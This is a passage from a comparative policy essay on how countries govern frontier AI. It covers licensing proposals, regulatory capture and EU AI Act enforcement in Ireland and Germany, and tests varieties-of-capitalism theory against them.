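The FDA's procedure is far easier to review because the agency has to explain a refusal, and the company can ask for a hearing and then appeal to a court. A statutory licence can still be slow. Ford waited more than seven years in New Jersey under a detailed statute, while Anthropic had Fable 5 back in 19 days. Informal control can respond to a sudden danger and end just as suddenly, but it is clearly less predictable and harder to review.

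Unpredictability may also harm safety by discouraging people from reporting problems. The partner that demonstrated the flaw in Fable was reportedly Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and one of its suppliers. If a report like that can lead to a model being shut down worldwide within hours, other partners may hesitate to report flaws. Hall and Soskice expected firms to withhold information from a government that might use it against them. A statute could reduce this fear by giving a company a fixed time to correct a reported flaw, except in an emergency.

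### Proposals for a statutory licence

Two days before Anthropic's models went offline, its chief executive, Amodei, called for something like a licence, under regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, the agency that certifies aircraft. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he wanted mandatory tests to cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research.

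In November, Amodei went further in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted outside evaluators inside the laboratories, a government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer used a much stronger model to help build the next one. These measures would extend control from a model's release to its development. Unlike a medicine, which normally harms nobody while it is in the laboratory, an AI model could do damage while only its developer is using it.

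Anthropic had been circulating a more cautious bill in Congress. Politico published it on 16 October, and The Next Web reported that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Evaluators would not have needed a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, although Anthropic said it would rewrite this wording because it was not precise enough.

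| Arrangement | What officials can do | If they do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| American medicines since 1962 | Refuse approval | The medicine stays off the market |
| EU rules for frontier models | Restrict or withdraw a model | The developer can release it |
| Executive Order 14409 | Test the model if the developer agrees | The developer can release it |
| Commerce Department's June letter | Grant or refuse an export licence | Foreign nationals get no access |
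| Anthropic's leaked bill | Ask a court to block the model | The developer can release it |

The burden of proof matters a good deal. Suppose officials think that a new model has a 10 per cent chance of enabling an attack that does $50 billion of damage. Two more months of testing would remove the danger, but the delay would cost society $1 billion. The expected damage avoided is $5 billion, so waiting is worthwhile. A licensing authority could withhold approval until the tests were finished. Under the leaked bill, officials would have to persuade a judge that a catastrophe was imminent, even though they thought there was a 90 per cent chance that the model would not enable such an attack.

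### Whose interests would a licence serve?

Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The usual form of this complaint is that large companies ask for expensive rules because smaller rivals cannot afford to follow them. The cost of a licence could have that effect. A $20 million review would take 0.04 per cent of annual revenue from a company that earns $50 billion, but 20 per cent from one that earns $100 million. The International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) warned that voluntary review, too, could turn into gatekeeping that favours established companies.

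*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture more widely, as industry influence that produces a policy against the public interest, including rules that are too weak. The 17 experts on American AI policy interviewed for the paper worried mostly about weak or missing regulation, and fifteen described companies shaping which problems policymakers discuss and which remedies they consider. The sample is small and the interviews predate the events of 2026, but the wider definition fits both complaints about Anthropic. Sacks objected that Anthropic's chief executive wanted rules that were too strict, while safety advocates objected that the company's bill was not strict enough.

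Neither complaint proves capture, because a company can benefit from a rule that is also good for the public. The details of a licence are better evidence of capture than its sponsor's motives. Exempting small developers would weaken Sacks's complaint, and letting officials withhold approval until they were satisfied would answer much of the advocates' complaint. Wei and colleagues also recommend building technical expertise inside government, since an authority that depends on developers to explain their own models will find it hard to refuse them approval.

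Officials could also use a licence to reward friends and punish critics. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) describes a hypothetical president who lets one party's campaign use a new model before an election and denies it to the other. It recommends that Congress allow temporary restrictions on a model, but with compulsory disclosure and court review. In his June essay, Amodei also asked for protection against political favouritism. Any country that licenses AI would need such safeguards, and they matter more where one office can decide alone and in secret, as the Commerce Department did in June.

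## Do countries adopt the AI rules their economies would predict?

A country's type of economy doesn't predict its AI rules well. The theory of two types of market economy implies that liability should be easier to run in liberal market economies and co-regulation in coordinated ones. Yet Ireland, a liberal market economy, has the same AI Act as Germany, a coordinated one. Japan is also a coordinated market economy, but its AI law has no fines. EU membership explains this pattern much better, though the same law could still work differently in the two types of economy.

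| Country | Type of economy | Predicted regime | Main AI safety instruments in 2026 | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Liberal | Liability | Lawsuits, state laws on frontier developers, informal federal control of releases | Partly |
| Britain | Liberal | Liability | Existing regulators; voluntary testing by the AI Security Institute | No |
| Ireland | Liberal | Liability | EU AI Act | No |
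| Germany | Coordinated | Co-regulation | EU AI Act | Yes |
| Denmark | Coordinated | Co-regulation | EU AI Act | Yes |
| Japan | Coordinated, mainly within company groups | Co-regulation, less strongly | AI Promotion Act: official guidance, no fines | Partly |
| South Korea | Not in Hall and Soskice's lists | None | AI Basic Act: legal duties, small fines | Cannot tell |
| France | Ambiguous | None | EU AI Act | Cannot tell |

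Germany and Denmark both fit the theory's predictions because of the same EU law, so they count as one piece of evidence. The mismatches don't refute the theory, because it is more about which regimes a country can run than which ones its parliament will choose.

### American state laws

The United States partly fits the prediction, since families have sued chatbot developers and Congress was still debating safety bills in the autumn of 2026. But its most important laws on frontier AI are state laws that don't rely on injured people suing.

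California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report on each new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, including a failure to follow the published plan. This is co-regulation, because the developer writes the detailed rules and the state can punish it for breaking them, but unlike German co-regulation, it doesn't need an industry association.

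California had considered a rule closer to liability. A 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm and let the attorney general sue if they failed and people were hurt. The governor vetoed it. One veto proves little, but California is the centre of American frontier AI, and it rejected the option that better fits the theory.

New York's similar RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is due to take effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. In 2024, Colorado passed a law on high-risk AI that resembles the EU's, then postponed it. The EU later postponed its own rules too.

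The federal government has tried to override such laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states that kept them. But an executive order can't repeal a state law, and Anthropic was still proposing a partial override in its draft bill in October 2026.

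### Britain, Japan and South Korea

Britain asks existing regulators to apply general principles to AI in their own fields. Its AI Security Institute tests frontier models, but developers take part voluntarily and the institute can't stop a release. In 2024 the government promised a law on the most powerful models, but it had not introduced one by early 2026. Britain therefore doesn't rely on American-style lawsuits or European co-regulation.

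Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 makes companies responsible for cooperating with government policy. Officials can investigate cases where AI has harmed people's rights and can advise companies, but the Act has no fines. Ministries also publish voluntary guidelines for businesses. This system depends on cooperation, as one would expect in a coordinated economy, but mostly between officials and individual companies. That is fairly close to what the theory implies for a country whose firms coordinate within company groups instead of sector-wide associations.

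South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, is stricter on paper. It requires risk management and human oversight for "high-impact" AI, labels on generated content, and safety measures for models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. The maximum fine is only 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government said it would not impose any for at least a year.

### How much does EU membership explain?

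At the start of 2026, only some of the six liberal and ten coordinated economies on Hall and Soskice's list had a national law that set enforceable AI safety duties across the economy.

| Type of economy | Has such a law, inside the EU | Has such a law, outside the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | 1 of 1 | 0 of 5 |
| Coordinated | 7 of 7 | 0 of 3 |

Every EU country had such a law and no other country did, so coordinated and liberal economies did not differ inside the EU or outside it. The theory seems to do well only when the two groups of countries are combined, since 7 of 10 coordinated economies had the law but only 1 of 6 liberal ones did.

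Switzerland's government, which runs a coordinated economy outside the EU, chose in February 2025 to adapt existing laws sector by sector. This is closer to Britain's approach than to Germany's. Norway, another coordinated economy, has been preparing to adopt the EU's AI Act because it belongs to the EU's single market.

EU membership determines which countries must follow the AI Act, whatever their type of economy. But the type of economy could have influenced the Act's content while it was being negotiated. Seven of the eight classified countries in the EU are coordinated, and a union of mostly liberal economies might have written a different law.

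### One AI Act in Ireland and Germany

Ireland and Germany are the clearest comparison because their legal duties are identical. Lynch and Davis (2026) explain in *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* that the duties on developers and users of AI were already part of Irish law because the EU's AI Act applies directly. Irish law only had to provide the authorities and the penalties. Germany completed its own enforcement law in the same month, July 2026.

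Both countries divided the work among many authorities. Ireland has 15 (The Irish Times, 2026). A new AI Office of Ireland coordinates them and gives them access to technical experts. Ireland chose this model to use its regulators' existing experience, according to the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *AI Office of Ireland established under the AI Regulation Bill 2026* (2026).

Germany gave the central role to the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator of energy, telecommunications, post and railways. It handles complaints and directly supervises uses of AI such as managing workers, education and critical infrastructure. Financial regulators, product safety authorities and the states remain responsible for their own areas. The Bundesnetzagentur (2026) calls this a "hybrid" approach and says it lets companies keep their existing contacts. The German system is somewhat more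 centralised than the Irish one, but this difference is hard to attribute to either type of economy.

German law does have one feature that the theory would predict. Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), the official text of the law, sets up a coordination centre at the Bundesnetzagentur. The centre must regularly involve unions, business, researchers, campaign groups and the states, and must help these groups and companies draw up voluntary codes of conduct. The federal institute for occupational safety will supply specialist knowledge to standards committees and companies. The main list of the Irish office's functions, in the Oireachtas' *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026* (2026), contains no comparable duty to involve unions or business, though the office could still consult them.

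German associations also took a close interest in who would enforce the rules. Bitkom, the digital industry association, called the Bundesnetzagentur's central role pragmatic. TÜV-Verband, the association of testing organisations, also welcomed it in *KI-MIG* and asked for rapid preparation. Its members may earn money from testing AI, so they have a commercial interest in a working system.

Ireland gives courts a larger part. Suppose a company in Dublin uses unlawful software to rank job applicants. For most of the Irish authorities, a fine would take five steps:

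1. An official investigates and sends the company a notice of suspected non-compliance.
2. The authority refers the case to an independent adjudicator.
3. The adjudicator decides whether the company broke the law and, if so, how much it should pay.
4. The company can appeal to a court.
5. If it doesn't, the authority asks the High Court to confirm the decision, and the fine takes effect only then.

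A German regulator normally imposes a fine itself, and a court hears the case only if the company objects. Ireland relies more on courts, as the theory predicts for a liberal economy, but the more likely reason is its constitution, which largely reserves the administration of justice to judges. Its parliament therefore has to be careful about letting officials impose large penalties.

### What would a difference in enforcement show?

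The fairest test would be to follow the same product in Germany and Ireland once the high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027. If the type of economy matters, German officials can be expected to settle more problems through associations and works councils, and Irish officials to use more formal notices and court orders.

Even a clear difference in enforcement between Ireland and Germany could have several causes. Ireland is much smaller, has a different legal tradition, and hosts the European headquarters of many American technology companies. Comparing both countries with Denmark could help test whether size matters, because Denmark is small like Ireland but has a coordinated economy like Germany's. The theory would gain support if Danish enforcement resembled Germany's, but size might be the better explanation if it resembled Ireland's.

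Comparisons within Germany could be even more informative, because many German workplaces lack a works council. Suppose, using invented figures, that employees make 20 complaints about hiring software per 100 companies using it in Ireland and 10 per 100 in Germany. Half the German companies have a works council and receive 5 complaints per 100, while the other half receive 15. If the two groups are otherwise alike, Germany would have 15 complaints per 100 without any councils, so works councils would explain half the gap with Ireland.

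Complaints are an imperfect measure, however, because a low number may mean that councils solved the problems early or that applicants didn't know software had rejected them. Researchers would also have to test the software itself.

### The concentration of political power

Some differences between the countries fit their political systems better than their economies. Ireland has a Westminster-style government that can usually rely on parliament's support. An Irish minister named the country's AI authorities by regulation on 29 July 2025, four days before the EU's deadline. Germany had to pass a full law and missed the deadline by almost a year.

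The Irish enforcement law also passed quickly. The government published the bill on 19 June 2026 and the president signed it on 21 July. According to Matheson's *Irish Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 signed into law* (2026), parliament passed it without amendment. Lynch and Davis, who brief members of parliament, didn't have time to compare other countries' arrangements in as much detail as they had planned.

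In Germany, the second chamber, which represents the states, had to consent to the law implementing the AI Act. Simmons & Simmons' *The German AI Act Implementing Law* (2026) dates the first chamber's vote to 11 June and the second's to 10 July. While the law was going through parliament, the Bundestag (2026) added a reference to a joint federal and state committee on AI. Sharing power with the states slowed Germany down but gave the people who would enforce the law more influence over it.

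How concentrated a government's power is doesn't explain how it chooses to use that power. Britain's government can legislate more freely than almost any other in a rich democracy, but it passed no general AI law. Danish governments often depend on agreements among several parties, yet in May 2025 Denmark became the first EU country to adopt a national law to enforce the EU AI Act.

### Where the developers are

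California regulates frontier developers partly because so many are there. In France and Germany, the hope that domestic developers would succeed had the opposite effect, leading both governments to protect them from regulation. In November 2023, during negotiations over the EU's AI Act, the two countries joined Italy in opposing strict legal duties for general-purpose AI models. They wanted developers to follow codes of conduct instead, at first without penalties. France had a promising new developer, Mistral, and Germany had Aleph Alpha. Their shared interest in domestic developers explains this joint position better than their types of economy, which differ.

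Enforcement of the EU's data protection law can depend heavily on where companies are based. The law has applied in both Ireland and Germany since 2018. The Irish authority fined Meta 1.2 billion euros in 2023, while one of the largest German fines was 35.3 million euros, which the Hamburg authority imposed on the clothing company H&M in 2020 for recording details of employees' private lives. Irish fines are larger mainly because Meta and several other large technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland. Ireland isn't necessarily more inclined to be strict, since its authority fined Meta only after other European regulators overruled its original proposal, which included no fine.

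In July 2026, an Irish minister described Ireland as home to many of the leading providers of AI models. Most of these companies have European offices there but train their models elsewhere. The European Commission also supervises general-purpose models itself, so Ireland will have less influence over frontier AI than it has had over personal data.

### Rivalry between states

Jacobides, Gawer and colleagues argue in *The Political Economy and Geopolitics of AI Regulation* (2025) that AI rules reflect both domestic political economy and competition between countries. Much of what governments have said fits the claim about competition. The Trump administration justified its attack on state AI laws partly by citing the need to stay ahead of other countries. Japan's government wants Japan to be the easiest place in the world to develop and use AI.

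Rivalry is almost too flexible an explanation, though, because it can make a government relax its rules so that domestic companies move faster, or tighten them so that foreigners can't use the best models. The United States did both within a few months when it attacked state laws and then controlled access to new models. A useful theory of rivalry would have to predict which a government will choose.

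### Studies that apply the theory to AI

Very few studies directly compare AI rules across types of capitalism. Those that do are small and mainly interpret policy documents. None measures whether a type of economy makes AI safer, or follows a rule from the statute to the company that has to obey it.

In *Negotiating the EU AI Act*, a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, Haziyev (2025) uses EU legal texts, national strategies and public statements to study why France and Germany had different priorities in the negotiations. Haziyev links Germany's cautious emphasis on legal clarity and accountability to its coordinated economy, federal system and debates on ethics, and attributes France's greater emphasis on innovation and European champions to its centralised state and wish for strategic independence.

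The argument is plausible but hard to test with two countries. France and Germany differ in their economies, constitutions and political debates, and Haziyev explains the result by combining five bodies of theory, any one of which could account for it. The two countries also sometimes agreed, as when they jointly opposed strict rules for general models in 2023.

Tonev (2024), in *From Models of Capitalism to Models of Regulation*, compares the United States with China, which he describes as a "state-permeated" economy, where the state holds both economic and political control. Tonev finds that China adopted binding rules earlier, including rules on recommendation algorithms in 2022, while the United States relied more on voluntary commitments and ethical principles. Both approaches fit the countries' economic models well.

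But the two countries also differ in whether they are democracies, and China's rules on generated content serve censorship as well as safety. Tonev relied on English translations of Chinese documents. The paper also leaves out national security, which was a reasonable limit in 2024 but excludes the export powers that the American government used to control AI models in 2026. Some of the evidence is also thin. For example, Tonev infers partly from OpenAI's name that the company strongly supports open-source AI, although it kept its leading models closed.

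The widest comparison is by Kumar et al., who coded 24 policy documents from 2018 to 2025. They scored how each region allocates social risks, divides regulatory authority, deals with labour and builds ethics into institutions. They then turned the scores into simple indices and identified five models:

- rights-based, in the EU
- market-driven, in the United States
- state-centric, in China
- hybrid, in Australia, Japan and Singapore
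- developmental, in India

These groups don't match the two types of economy. Australia, a liberal market economy, is in the same group as Japan, a coordinated one. Because the EU counts as one case, the comparison can't show any difference between Ireland and Germany. The seven jurisdictions average fewer than four documents each, so one unusual document could noticeably change a score. Kumar et al. attribute the differences to long-standing institutions and not to ethical principles alone, but documents are better evidence of what governments promise than of what they enforce.

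*Artificial Intelligence*, a literature review from the French university Sciences Po, finds that political scientists often use the concept of AI imprecisely and pay too little attention to how it differs from earlier technologies. This helps to explain why better studies are scarce. A hiring program, a factory robot and a frontier model all count as AI, but a works council has some influence over the first two and almost none over the third. A study that groups all three together could easily miss a real effect of the type of economy.

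### Do the two types still describe today's economies?

A prediction may also fail because the country's label is out of date. Bartha (2024), in *Changes in varieties of capitalism within the OECD between 2010 and 2020*, sorted 34 rich and middle-income countries using 24 indicators, each running from 1 for the worst country to 7 for the best. Averaging them gives each country three scores: one for its future prospects (such as education, research and renewable energy), one for its position in the world economy, and one for current conditions at home. A score of 4 or more counts as high.

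The 2020 results split the old liberal group in half. The United States, Britain and Australia are in an "open market-based" group with Luxembourg. Ireland, Canada and New Zealand are in a "human capital-based" group with Germany, the Netherlands, Switzerland and the Nordic countries. Japan is in a group of its own, and Austria is in a "government-led" group with France, South Korea and Estonia.

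The study groups Ireland with Germany, but that is weak evidence that similar economies explain why the two enforce the AI Act in similar ways. Its indicators include pension savings and English test scores, and only a few concern how firms cooperate. A rich country with good schools can score like Germany without having associations like Germany's. The cut-off also exaggerates small differences. The United States and Canada fell into different groups because they scored 3.9 and 4.0 for future prospects.

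Bartha reports that about half the countries changed groups between 2010 and 2020. The true number is uncertain because the 2010 groups don't always match the published scores. For example, Germany scored 3.7 for conditions at home that year but appears in the group that requires a high score on all three measures.

Other evidence also suggests that the labels "liberal" and "coordinated" should be used with care. Ireland had national wage agreements between government, unions and employers from 1987 to 2009, so it was an unusual liberal economy even when Hall and Soskice wrote. Fewer German employees now have a works council, and American markets have shifted towards oligopoly. Bartha notes that Soskice, one of the theory's founders, has since put the United States in a category of its own because of its unique role in disruptive innovation. If the United States is not a typical liberal economy,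 its AI policy is a poor basis for predicting what Britain, Ireland or Canada will do.
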